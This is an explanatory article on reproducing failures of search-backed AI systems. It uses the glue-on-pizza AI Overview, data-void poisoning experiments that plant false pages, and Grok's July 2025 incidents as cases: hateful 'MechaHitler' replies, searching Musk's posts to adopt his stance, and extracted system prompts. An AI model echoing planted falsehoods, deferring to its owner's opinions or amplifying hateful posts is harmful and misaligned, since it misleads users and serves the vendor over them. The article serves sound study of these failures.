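# Reproducing the misbehavior of search-backed AI systems when the web keeps changing

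## How a search-backed answer is made and what can change before a rerun

A search-backed AI system is a language model connected to a search engine. It can fetch web pages or posts while answering a question, and it usually lists some of them as sources. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all work this way at least some of the time. So do Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some of its search results, which by Google's count reach more than 2 billion people. When such a system gives a false or harmful answer, someone often posts a screenshot, and other people type in the same question to see whether it happens again. Often it doesn't, and it is hard to tell what that means because almost every part of the process that produced the original answer may have changed since.

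*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI Overview that appeared in December 2025 for the query "who won jake paul or anthony joshua", some hours before the two men were due to box. The overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but the only one that made that claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. By the next morning the web was full of real fight reports, so a correct answer to the same query would have been almost no evidence of what the system had said the night before.

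### From question to answer

For a question like that one, the system first has to decide whether to search at all. In many products, the model makes this decision by outputting either an answer or a search request. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude generally searches for news, prices and scores, but not for established facts or creative writing. A system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's question) can make a search more or less likely. Whether the model searches can also depend on the interface. OpenAI offers developers one in which the model always searches and another in which it may not.

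A model's choice of whether to search can affect its accuracy. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked several systems for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. GPT-4o with an optional search tool ran no searches and got every one right. The same set-up reported the boxer Ricky Hatton as alive when "ricky hatton cause of death" was a trending query. A new model or an edited system prompt can change which questions trigger a search, so a rerun may answer from training what the original run answered from the web.

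If the system searches, the model writes the queries, often in words the user didn't use. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after getting the first results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The query can also draw on the user's rough location and saved memories. If a user once mentioned being vegan, for example, a question about nearby restaurants may lead to a search for vegan ones. Identical prompts from two people can therefore produce different searches. Google's version, which it calls query fan-out, turns one question into several simultaneous searches. Google's guide for site owners gives the example of a question about a weedy lawn, which becomes searches such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

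These queries usually go to an index, which is a stored copy of the web. AI Overviews use the same index and ranking systems as ordinary Google Search. The copy can be out of date because the crawler may take from several days to several months to revisit a page, according to Google's *AI features and your website*, an older version of that guide. After an owner corrects a false page, answers can keep drawing on the old text for a while, and a tester who opens the page during that time will find nothing wrong with it. A source can also drop out even if its text hasn't changed. The older guide required only that a page be in the index and eligible to appear with a snippet (a short extract). The current one also requires that the site be included in generative AI features in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners.

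Search rankings change even faster than the index. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training AI research agents, reports that 100 queries sent to Google twice at nearly the same moment returned noticeably different results, and that the gap was wider after a week. These differences came from the search engine alone, before any model wrote an answer. The user's device and location can also matter. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries at the same moment under different settings and compared the sources that AI Overviews cited. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both, so 1 means identical and 0 means nothing shared. The similarity was 0.66 with the same device and city, 0.64 with a different city, and 0.55 between phone and desktop. So if the report came from a phone and the rerun happens on a laptop, the two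 may well rely on different pages even if no time has passed.

The system then turns the search results into text for the model to read. Some systems use only snippets, while others also open pages and look for passages within them. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high setting for how much of the search results the model receives. In recent versions of Claude's search tool, the model also writes and runs a short program that filters the results. Only what passes the filter reaches the context window, the text the model works from, so even the top-ranked page can contribute nothing to the answer.

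The model then writes the answer from the prompt, its instructions, its training and the retrieved text. It does this piece by piece, usually with some element of chance at each step. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved, and 0 is the minimum. Kirsten and colleagues asked Google twice, five minutes apart, whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. The first AI Overview answered no and the second answered yes. They found such reversals in all five AI systems they tested, including those they had set to temperature 0. When a closed product reverses its answer, outsiders can't be sure whether the cause was chance or a change in the retrieved pages. Changes in the pages do affect the wording, though. When Grossman and colleagues made cosmetic edits to 200 queries ("what's" for "what is", or an added question mark), the AI Overviews whose sources changed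 most also tended to change most in their text. The correlation between source similarity and text similarity was 0.62.

Over weeks or months, the vendor may also replace the model or rewrite its instructions. Google notes that even on a single day, AI Overviews and AI Mode (its conversational form of search) may use different models and show different links, so rerunning a query in one does not test the other.

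The system then attaches citations to passages in the answer. These cover only some of the pages the model consulted. OpenAI, for example, shows the most relevant references as inline citations and provides a separate, longer list of every URL the model consulted. The citations may omit a page that shaped the answer or, as in the boxing case, include one that had nothing to do with the error.

Finally, the product has its own rules about whether to show an answer. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in the spring of 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for all others. So a tester who shortens a reported question to keywords may get no overview and wrongly conclude that the problem is gone. Reruns are also less reliable for fresh news. Grossman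 and colleagues got overviews for 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% of older ones, a difference they think may reflect a deliberate guardrail. A vendor can also block the answer to one embarrassing query without changing the system that produced it.

### What an outsider can see

Testers can use the product's page, as any user would, or the developer interface, through which programmers send prompts to a model and get back a structured record. A trace is a full record of one run, including the prompt, the queries, the results, the pages opened and the final answer.

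| What may have changed | On the product's page | Through a developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| A web page's text | Yes, if someone saved the old version | Yes, if someone saved the old version |
| The index's copy of that page | No, except to the page's owner | No |
| The ranking | Only as different links | Only as different links |
| The queries | Mostly not | Usually |
| The text placed before the model | No | Mostly not |
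| The model | Sometimes, by name | Yes, by name |
| The system prompt | Seldom | The tester writes one; the product's own is missing |
| A rule that hides the answer | Only as a missing answer or a brief notice | The product's display rules are missing |

The fifth row is the most awkward, because many disputes could be settled with the exact text the model received. Anthropic returns the address, title and age of each search result, but it encrypts the page text, and a citation quotes at most 150 characters. The sample output in Google's documentation for Gemini developers includes the queries and links each citation to a segment of the answer, but its search-result entry contains only a box of search suggestions. OpenAI says it provides a complete list of web addresses and "usually (but not always)" includes the queries. An outsider can fetch those addresses again but has to guess which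 part and version of each page the model received.

Changes in ranking are also hard to trace. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for search that starts from images, used a commercial search service that exposed no version number for its ranking model. The researchers instead recorded the provider, query, rank, address, title, snippet and time of each result. Such a log can show that the ranking differed between two days, but not why.

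The developer interface gives the better trace, but it traces a different system from the product. AI Overviews run on a custom version of Gemini. Grossman and colleagues compared the sources used by AI Overviews with those used by Gemini 2.5 Flash, run through the developer interface with Google Search switched on, and found an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.11. Each system's sources were closer to ordinary Google results than to the other's. A clean trace from Gemini is therefore rather weak evidence about what happened inside an AI Overview.

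### Three things people mean by reproduction

After doing all this, a tester who wants to say whether the failure "reproduced" needs to define the word. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) surveyed the definitions used in science, found little agreement, and proposed three degrees of reproducibility. An experiment is outcome reproducible if the rerun yields the same raw output. It is analysis reproducible if the output differs but the same analysis still leads to the same interpretation. It is interpretation reproducible if both the output and the analysis differ but the conclusion still stands. The degrees nest, since the same output allows the same analysis and conclusion.

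For search-backed systems, the nearest equivalents are getting the same output again, finding the same failure rate, and showing that the failure has the same cause. Achieving one of these does not necessarily mean achieving the others, as an invented example shows.

Suppose the footbridge in the village of Tarn Hollow is open, but a system tells a walker, "The bridge collapsed in 2019." Someone asks the system the same question 100 times that day. Thirty answers wrongly describe the bridge as closed, and the traces point to an April Fools' post on a hiking forum. A month later, three people ask it again.

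- Marta gets the original sentence back, word for word. But only 2 of her 100 answers are wrong, and the forum has since deleted the post. Her traces show that the model has confused Tarn Hollow with another village, whose bridge really did collapse in 2019. She has the same output, with a different rate and a different cause.
- Owen finds 30 wrong answers in 100, exactly as before. None of them mentions a collapse. They describe a closure for repairs, which comes from an old council notice that has climbed the rankings. He has the same rate and nothing else.
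- Ruth saved a copy of the forum post. She places it before the model herself (a supplied-document run), and 90 of 100 answers are wrong, none in the original words. Without the post, none are wrong. Together with the original traces, that is good evidence that the post caused the first failure, though she has matched neither the sentence nor the rate.

Which result matters depends on the purpose. A vendor that wants to repair the fault needs Ruth's result, while anyone estimating how many walkers turned back needs a count like Owen's. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which presents a test for search agents, makes a similar distinction. All its searches run through a commercial service that doesn't disclose its index or ranking, so it treats exact repetition as unachievable and a score as an average over the service's changing states. It also recommends looking for the cause of any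 single wrong run before blaming the model, since the cause may just be the order of the search results that day.

### Where investigators disagree

In the boxing case, some would blame retrieval, since a satirical post should never have been among the sources. Others would blame generation, since the model repeated a claim that none of the other cited pages made. Large studies have not settled this dispute. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined citations from ten models by five providers and found that differences between providers explained 88–96% of the variance in citation quality. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that the search system matters more than the model. But each provider has its own models as well as its own search system, so a gap between providers cannot by itself separate the two effects, and Seo and colleagues call the division of labor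 between them opaque. In the same data, 30.6% of citations misrepresented the page they pointed to, which better search results would not obviously fix.

The other dispute is whether to test with saved search results or on the live product. *LongSearchEval* (2026), another benchmark for search agents, distinguishes between recalculating results using saved records, which anyone can repeat, and going back to the live web, where pages "may change, redirect, disappear, or become blocked". Those who favor fixed conditions want to save the search results once and replay them, so that only the model can vary. Supporters of live testing reply that people use the whole system, including its current index, hidden instructions and display rules. The choice is especially hard for AI Overviews because nobody outside Google can freeze one, so a fixed test has to substitute another model and search setup.

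## The view that retrieved pages cause the failure

On one view, a search-backed system mostly repeats what it finds. If it gives a wrong answer, a page was wrong, the search engine ranked that page too high, or nobody had published anything better. People who hold this view would correct the page, fix the ranking or publish the missing information, and they see little need to study the model. Google made roughly this case in May 2024, after an AI Overview recommended putting glue on pizza.

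### The glue-on-pizza case

Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in mid-May. On May 22, an X user posted one that had appeared for the query "cheese not sticking to pizza". According to Digital Trends, its suggestions included adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce" for more tackiness.

The advice closely matched an 11-year-old joke on Reddit by a user called Fucksmith. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quoted more of the comment, which promised "a little unique flavor" and recommended Elmer's school glue. Google was paying Reddit about $60 million a year for its content. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* blamed Google's AI for the episode, not Reddit or the people who joke there.

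Some of the strangest overviews began to disappear soon after people shared them. Business Insider quoted Google spokesperson Meghann Farnsworth as saying the company was "taking swift action" to remove overviews for certain queries under its content policies. Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter, had baked a pizza with an eighth of a cup of glue in the sauce and eaten a few bites.

### Google's explanation

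In *AI Overviews*, a Google blog post of May 30, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that the company built overviews to show only information that top web results support. She said they therefore "generally don't 'hallucinate'" and that their errors usually come from a misread query, a misread nuance on a page, or a shortage of good information.

Reid's main example was "How many rocks should I eat?", a question that practically nobody had asked Google before the screenshots spread. Hardly any serious pages discuss it, but a geological software company had republished a satirical page that does. The overview, in Reid's words, "faithfully linked" to one of the few sites that addressed the question. Reid attributed the glue answer to sarcastic posts on discussion forums.

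The post also warned that many of the screenshots were fakes. Reid wrote that overviews about depression, leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant "never appeared", and that anyone who saw such a screenshot should run the search to check. That check is a sensible way to catch forgeries, but it works badly once a company has started removing real answers.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes. The ones Reid listed affect which text may enter an overview or which queries get one. They include limits on satire and on forum posts and other user-generated content that could mislead, and better detection of nonsensical queries. None of the listed changes affects how the model reads a page, which fits Google's view that the fault lay mainly in retrieval.

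Outside measurements suggest that Google cut back on Reddit, at least for a time. The marketing-software firm SE Ranking analyzed 100,000 search terms and found that Reddit had dropped out of the ten most-used sources, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews relying much less on Reddit, new data suggests* (2024). The Verge reported similar data from another firm, BrightEdge, and a Google spokesperson's objection that the findings didn't match what the company had seen. If the drop happened, it didn't last, since by 2026 Reddit was the fourth-most-cited source in AI Overviews, according to an analysis by the AI company Oumi described in Popular Science's *Study*.

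### Data voids

Reid called the rock question a "data void". Golebiewski and boyd (2018) use the term in *Data Voids* for searches where the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A search engine orders pages partly by how well they match the query and partly by what earlier searchers did with the results. It has plenty of both kinds of information for "basketball". Golebiewski and boyd found that the first page of results for "Harrold-Oklaunion", a Texas town of about 500 people, was mostly automatically generated weather and directory listings, and that there was almost no record of anyone searching for the town. They thought that one new website with a little optimization could reach the top fairly easily.

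A rare query can yield a single bad source because a ranking only orders the available pages, so something comes first even when all of them are poor. Someone looking at a list of results might notice that it consists of blogs and fringe forums, but that warning sign is mostly lost when an AI system blends them into a paragraph.

A data void can also be temporary. After the mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people searched for a town that few had looked up before, and for some hours there was little reliable material about it. Activists took advantage of this to link the gunman to the left-wing Antifa movement. The boxing query met a similar shortage, since no true report of the result could exist before the fight.

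Low-quality voids seem to be rare. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected Google results for 1.4 million queries shared on social media, and their classifier labeled between 0.44% and 1.16% of the result pages as low-quality voids. That fits Google's repeated defense that its worst answers came from uncommon queries. Over gaps of about five months, roughly two-thirds of the addresses returned for a typical query changed, but the average quality of the sites barely did. A tester who returns to a void after that long may therefore find different pages that are just as bad.

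The strongest experimental support for the retrieval view is from October 2026. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, invented 56 harmless false claims on topics with almost no coverage, such as the idea that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red. They published one web page for each and then put questions about them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The page turned up in 31% of 504 answers, nearly always as a citation. What mattered most was how easily a search engine could find it:

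| Where the page was | Share of answers in which it turned up |
|---|---|
| An established site that Google indexed automatically | 56% |
| A new site that the researchers submitted to Google | 29% |
| A new site left for search engines to discover | 0% |

The choice of AI system made no statistically significant difference overall. If the model were the main cause, some systems would probably have done clearly better than others. Still, 56 topics are too few to detect small differences, and each system used its own search tool.

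### Why the advice came back in June

About three weeks after the first report, Colin McMillen, a former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza". The AI Overview again suggested an eighth of a cup. In *Google still recommends glue for your pizza*, an article for The Verge, Lopatto noted that the overview now cited Notopoulos's account of eating the glue pizza.

So press coverage of the error had become its new source. 9to5Google explained that Google had stopped showing overviews for the queries that first produced the advice, but McMillen had worded the question differently. Limits on forum posts would not have helped either, because the source was Business Insider, a news site. Golebiewski and boyd had described the same problem six years earlier, writing that "even headlines intended to negate rumors can help spread them".

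Other journalists had trouble repeating McMillen's result. 9to5Google got no overview and concluded that Google had already disabled it. Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, reports that Fortune's reporters tried several searches about pizza, cheese and glue and got none. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) reports no overview either, but the search returned a featured snippet, a passage Google copies from a web page and displays prominently, without generative AI. The snippet highlighted the words "an eighth of a cup" from a recent news article.

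Lopatto's own search also returned the eighth of a cup, and 9to5Google counted this as confirmation. But the caption under The Verge's screenshot describes a snippet of The Verge's own text, so it is unclear whether that search produced an AI Overview. Snippets and overviews are easy to mix up. In January 2026, Google executive Rajan Patel confirmed that Google sometimes shows a featured snippet when it can't generate an overview, and admitted that the display isn't as clear as it should be (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Falls Back To Featured Snippets When AI Overviews Don't Generate*, 2026).

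The snippet is probably the best evidence in this affair for the retrieval view. The snippet feature has no generative model, yet it displayed the same bad advice, so generation can't be essential to this kind of failure. The new citation also supports this view. Notopoulos's article did not exist when the first overview appeared, so the answer had evidently changed with the web.

### Where the view runs into trouble

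Anyone who read the whole June source, though, would get the right answer. *Google AI said to put glue in pizza* (Notopoulos, 2024) identifies the advice as a Reddit joke that Google's AI had failed to recognize, and tells readers in capital letters not to eat glue. The overview included the quantity from the article but left out the warning.

Lopatto put the same question to Perplexity, which advised strongly against glue and explained that the idea came from an old Reddit joke that Google's AI had treated as fact. Perplexity must have had some account of the episode, and it used that account correctly. The comparison is imperfect because Perplexity may have found different articles, but it suggests that coverage of the error was not enough by itself to reproduce it.

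The May answer doesn't fit the data-void explanation well either. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* objects that getting cheese to stick to pizza is an ordinary question, which Google's older search handled easily, so good advice was presumably available. Chirag Shah, an online search specialist at the University of Washington, blamed both retrieval and generation in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong*. He thought retrieval had wrongly treated the joke as a suitable source because it was relevant to the query. "Just because it's relevant doesn't mean it's right," Shah said, adding that the generation step doesn't check for this.

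The same article describes a case in which the source was sound. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked how many Muslim presidents the United States has had. The AI Overview answered that there had been one, Barack Obama. It drew on an academic book chapter whose title asks whether Obama was America's first Muslim president, but reversed the chapter's point. Reid acknowledges such misreadings in her post but says they occurred in a small number of cases.

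Some failures involve no misleading page. In April 2025 people discovered that they could type an invented saying into Google, add the word "meaning", and get an explanation. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got an AI Overview about how even well-intentioned people cannot stop a large, destructive event. Google told Android Authority (*Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions*, 2025) that its systems look for the most relevant results in the "limited web content available". The lack of pages may well explain why nothing corrected the answer, but the meaning itself came from the model, because no page could have explained a saying that Willison had only just invented. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that overviews generally don't make things up.

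Oumi's analysis found AI Overviews accurate about nine times in ten. Popular Science reports that, in the same analysis, 5% of accurate answers and 7% of inaccurate ones cited Facebook, the second-most-cited source. If weak sources caused most errors, one might expect a wider gap. However, this is only one site, and a citation doesn't show which page an error came from.

Even in Guerra and colleagues' experiment, what happened after retrieval mattered. Of the answers that used the false page, 73% gave no warning about it. Only 16% included a warning when the question was neutral, compared with 41% when it was skeptical. The false pages were the same in both conditions, so something other than their content affected whether the answer warned the reader.

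### What evidence would separate page from model

A page can be necessary for a failure without being sufficient. The Reddit joke was necessary if the overview would have been harmless without it. It was sufficient only if a system that received the joke would pass it on as advice whatever its model or instructions. The two claims need different tests:

- To find out whether the joke was necessary, a tester would remove it, leave all the other retrieved text in place, and run the query many times. If the glue disappears from the answers, the joke was necessary in that setting.
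- To find out whether it was sufficient, the tester would keep the retrieved text fixed and change the model or its instructions. If some versions ignore the joke or label it as one, it was not.
- To test the data-void explanation, the tester would keep the joke and add good pages about pizza. An answer that still recommends glue can't be blamed on a lack of better sources.

Each of the first two changes might fix the failure. In that case the page and the model were both causes, and the blame can't be split between them in fixed percentages. A vendor could fix either one, but changing the model or its instructions would probably do more good, since it might also deal with jokes that nobody has found yet.

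*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a quicker rule that needs only the trace of the failed run. An error counts as a retrieval failure if the retrieved text lacked what a correct answer needed, and as a generation failure if the text was adequate but didn't support the system's answer. If the text was adequate and did support the answer, the presumed cause is a marking mistake, and a person reviews the case. The rule was right about the cause for 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers with planted causes.

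Under this rule, the Obama answer is a generation failure if the model received enough of the chapter to make its point clear. The glue answer is harder to classify. If the search returned only the joke, retrieval was at fault. But the overview said that you can "also" add glue, which suggests that it contained ordinary tips too. The retrieved text would then have been adequate, and the answer would have faithfully repeated both the tips and the joke. The rule has no category for an answer that is faithful to its source but repeats a claim nobody should believe.

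Whether retrieval caused the June answer depends on the exact text that reached the model, which the citation does not show. Notopoulos's article includes a sentence saying that Google recommended an eighth of a cup, and its warnings are elsewhere on the page. If the search system passed on only a short extract around that sentence, the warnings never reached the model, and the fault lay in how retrieval cut up a good page. If the model received the whole article, it ignored a warning in capital letters.

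Testers who control the system can measure the effect of a retrieved page directly. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) describes experiments that insert a known fault into one step of a run, repeat the later steps, and count how often the final answer is still correct. For the pizza query, testers would count how often a system that receives the joke still gives sound advice. A rate near zero across many models would strongly support the retrieval view. Testers could measure that rate for substitute models, but not for the AI Overview of May 2024, because Reid's post doesn't include the text that Google's model received.

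## The view that the model and its instructions cause the failure

Proponents of the rival view blame the model and its instructions for a bad answer, even when the answer comes from a bad source. In most products the model decides whether to search, writes the queries, picks which results to open and chooses what to repeat, and the vendor's instructions can influence each step. They would retrain the model or rewrite its system prompt rather than try to change the web. Much of their best evidence comes from July 2025 and concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that can search the web and posts on the social network X.

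### How much the model decides

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. To see how much instructions contribute to such gaps, the researchers took three OpenAI models whose system prompts other people had extracted and put online. They gave each model the search instructions of the other two and counted the prompts that led to a search:

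| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | With o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

Both the model and its instructions affected the count, but the model had the larger effect. Changing the instructions moved a model's count by at most 162, while replacing GPT-5.3-chat with o4-mini under the same instructions raised it by between 338 and 495.

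Models also differ in how they use the same documents. For *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built 1,000 small fictional worlds so that models could not answer from memory. They also built a keyword search tool that always returns the same results for the same query. In one experiment, the user asked a question, suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. The suggestion cut accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5.

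The models that did worse went wrong at different steps. After a wrong suggestion, Luna's searches were 55.5 points less likely to return any document that contradicted it. The documents and the search tool had not changed, so the difference came from Luna's queries, which tended to repeat the wrong name. MiniMax M2.5 found contradicting documents about as often as before, but in 45% of the runs where it opened one, it still seemed to adopt the user's wrong answer.

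Adding a sentence to the system prompt that told the model to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5.

The experiments also give the retrieval view some support. When Xiao and Yu swapped two search results so that the misleading document came first, the share of wrong answers rose by 7.6 points for GLM-5 and 66 points for MiniMax. The bad ranking did harm, but how much depended heavily on the model. The documents were only about 18 words long, so the figures may not carry over to real web pages.

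A model may answer wrongly even when it retrieves good pages. In tests on health questions, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that a mistaken assumption in the question often outweighed helpful documents. The same risk applies to news questions with false premises.

Instructions can also filter out sources. In February 2025, Grok's system prompt briefly included an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, as Read recounts in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*. xAI blamed an employee for the instruction. During that time, an accurate page could have ranked first in the search results without influencing the answer.

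### The antisemitic replies of July 8

Grok has a public account on X that replies when users tag it. On July 8, users were discussing a troll account that had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". One asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", according to PolitiFact. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused the account's replies that evening.

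Three days later the company published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update late on July 7 had added a set of outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see which of them matter, and named three lines as responsible:

- One told Grok that "you tell it like it is" and are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
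- Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and to reflect them in the response.
- The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI said these lines made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its core values and reinforce hateful posts earlier in the same thread.

Ablation can show that a line was necessary for the failure, just as removing the Reddit joke could for the glue advice. But xAI's explanation doesn't include counts of bad replies with and without each line, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect was. They couldn't easily repeat the test either. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that the line about offending people is missing from the prompt history xAI had published.

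Some observers doubted that a prompt could have such a large effect. Before xAI explained the failure, users blamed an instruction that looked fairly harmless. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *No Grok No* that the same instruction would not have caused anything similar in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and he suspected that xAI had also trained the model further. His view is compatible with xAI's account. An instruction to match the tone of a post does little harm if the model refuses to match hatred, so the three lines may have been necessary but not sufficient.

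Mowshowitz also reported that Grok's private chat tab behaved normally throughout. This is only weak evidence that the public account's different instructions caused the failure, because that account also had X threads in its input and may have been running a different model. According to Read, a tester named Wyatt Walls suspected that it was already running the unreleased Grok 4.

### The search for Musk's opinions

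xAI unveiled Grok 4 on July 9. Within a day or so, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, a blog post of July 11, describes a careful replication. He bought a subscription and typed: "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." It worked on the first attempt. The trace shows Grok noting that it has no personal opinions but that searching might help with a controversial topic. It then ran two queries:

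- a web search for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict"
- a search of X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", which returns only Musk's own posts

Together they returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. Grok answered "Israel".

Another user got "Palestine" from the same prompt. In that run, Grok searched X for posts by its own account, found no recent ones on the subject, and then searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict". The queries suggest that the same behavior occurred in both runs, since each time Grok searched for an existing position to adopt, either its owner's or its own. A tester who looked only at the one-word answers would have recorded a failed reproduction.

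Willison then changed "who do you" to "who should one", as the user who got "Palestine" had suggested. Grok ran three web searches and two X searches, then wrote a long answer despite the one-word limit, with a table comparing the arguments on each side. Apparently the original wording made Grok treat the question as being about itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that the news agency AFP found "Should we colonize Mars?" also sent Grok to Musk's posts. However, a search for that question might lead to his posts anyway, because he is so closely associated with Mars. In most of AFP's tests, Grok didn't mention him.

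Willison found no hidden instruction to follow Musk, though that was the obvious explanation. He asked Grok for its system prompt and posted the reply on GitHub (simonw, 2025). The reply doesn't mention Musk, and it includes an instruction to "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions. Grok's 54 citations about Musk don't fit that instruction. Willison also asked for the search tool's instructions, which didn't mention Musk either.

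A model could leave lines out when it recites its prompt, but Willison thought concealment unlikely because the prompt allows Grok to share its guidelines with users who ask. He guessed that the behavior was unintended. The prompt opens with "You are Grok 4 built by xAI", and the model has learned that Musk owns xAI, so a question about its opinion may lead it to Musk's. According to UNB, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, similarly said that Grok may treat such questions as requests for the opinion of xAI or Musk.

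Experiments on other models make this plausible. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were "Kingo", a fictional AI, and the models then strongly favored the fictional company said to have trained it. The study measured word associations, not searches, but it shows that telling a model who it is can have effects that the instruction doesn't mention.

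The tendency also differs between models. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Three Claude models gave lower odds when the question mentioned investing in Anthropic than when it mentioned other companies. Two GPT models showed no such tilt toward OpenAI, and Gemini had a slight tilt against Google. Willison's guess could be tested directly by changing only the opening line of Grok's prompt and counting how often Grok still searched for Musk.

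Retrieval is harder to blame for this incident than for the other two, because a search for Musk's posts correctly returned them. In another run that AFP described, Grok searched for his views on the New York mayoral election and noted that his latest posts didn't mention it. It then warned that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". No page had supplied Musk's opinion of those proposals, so the model apparently inferred it.

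### The surname

On July 13, the X user Riley Goodside asked Grok 4 Heavy, which costs $300 a month, to return its surname and no other text. It answered "Hitler" in five separate chats. TechIssuesToday (2025) found that other users got "Smith", "4" or "none", and that some got "Hitler" from the ordinary Grok 4.

xAI said that Grok, having no surname, had searched the internet and found a viral meme about its calling itself MechaHitler. Posts about the surname itself soon became another source. One user shared a trace in which Grok noted that "recent X posts show Grok 4 Heavy replying 'Hitler'" to this question. As with the glue on pizza, people who publicized the failure were helping to reproduce it. Goodside's five matching answers make a chance slip unlikely, but all five may have drawn on the same posts.

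Grok 4 Heavy's instructions were harder to check than the ordinary Grok 4's. An anonymous user reported that Heavy wouldn't show them, though Willison later thought this might be a display bug. He also said that when Heavy did print some of its prompt, it might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt through search and copied it. This could happen with any search-backed system whose instructions are online, so a printed prompt is better evidence when the trace shows no search.

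### What xAI's changes did to later attempts

On July 15, xAI announced that it had "tweaked the prompts" to deal with both problems. It confirmed Willison's guess about Musk, explaining that the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and, to align itself with the company, searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Willison (2025) copied the changes from xAI's GitHub page. Under one new line, responses "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Under another, when asked about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences, the model was to distrust outside sources about itself, rely on its own knowledge, and avoid searching.

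After that, entering Willison's prompt no longer repeated his test. "Who do you support" asks about a preference, so the new instructions discourage any search, and a trace without Musk in it shows only that Grok is following them. The model may still have the old tendency. xAI seemed to think so, since two days earlier it had written in a comment in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

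The announcement date doesn't reliably separate the old system from the fixed one either. A copy of the prompt that an outside user posted as *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025) already contains the line about identity. It also lets Grok ignore a forced format on subjective political questions, so the demand for a one-word answer may have stopped working before xAI announced anything. The copy also shortens "all parties/stakeholders" to "all parties". That edit may be a response to a theory, described by Read, that Grok counted Musk among its stakeholders, though xAI may have had another reason. If the copy is genuine, reruns on July 13 and 14 may have tested a partly fixed system.

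Researchers can make the same mistake long afterwards. *Don't Change My View* (2025) prints what it calls the original Grok 4 system prompt, but that prompt includes the identity line and an instruction to reject Grok's earlier vulgar output. Neither is in Willison's copy of July 11. Anyone who used this version to recreate the Musk searches would be testing a prompt that already contained part of the fix.

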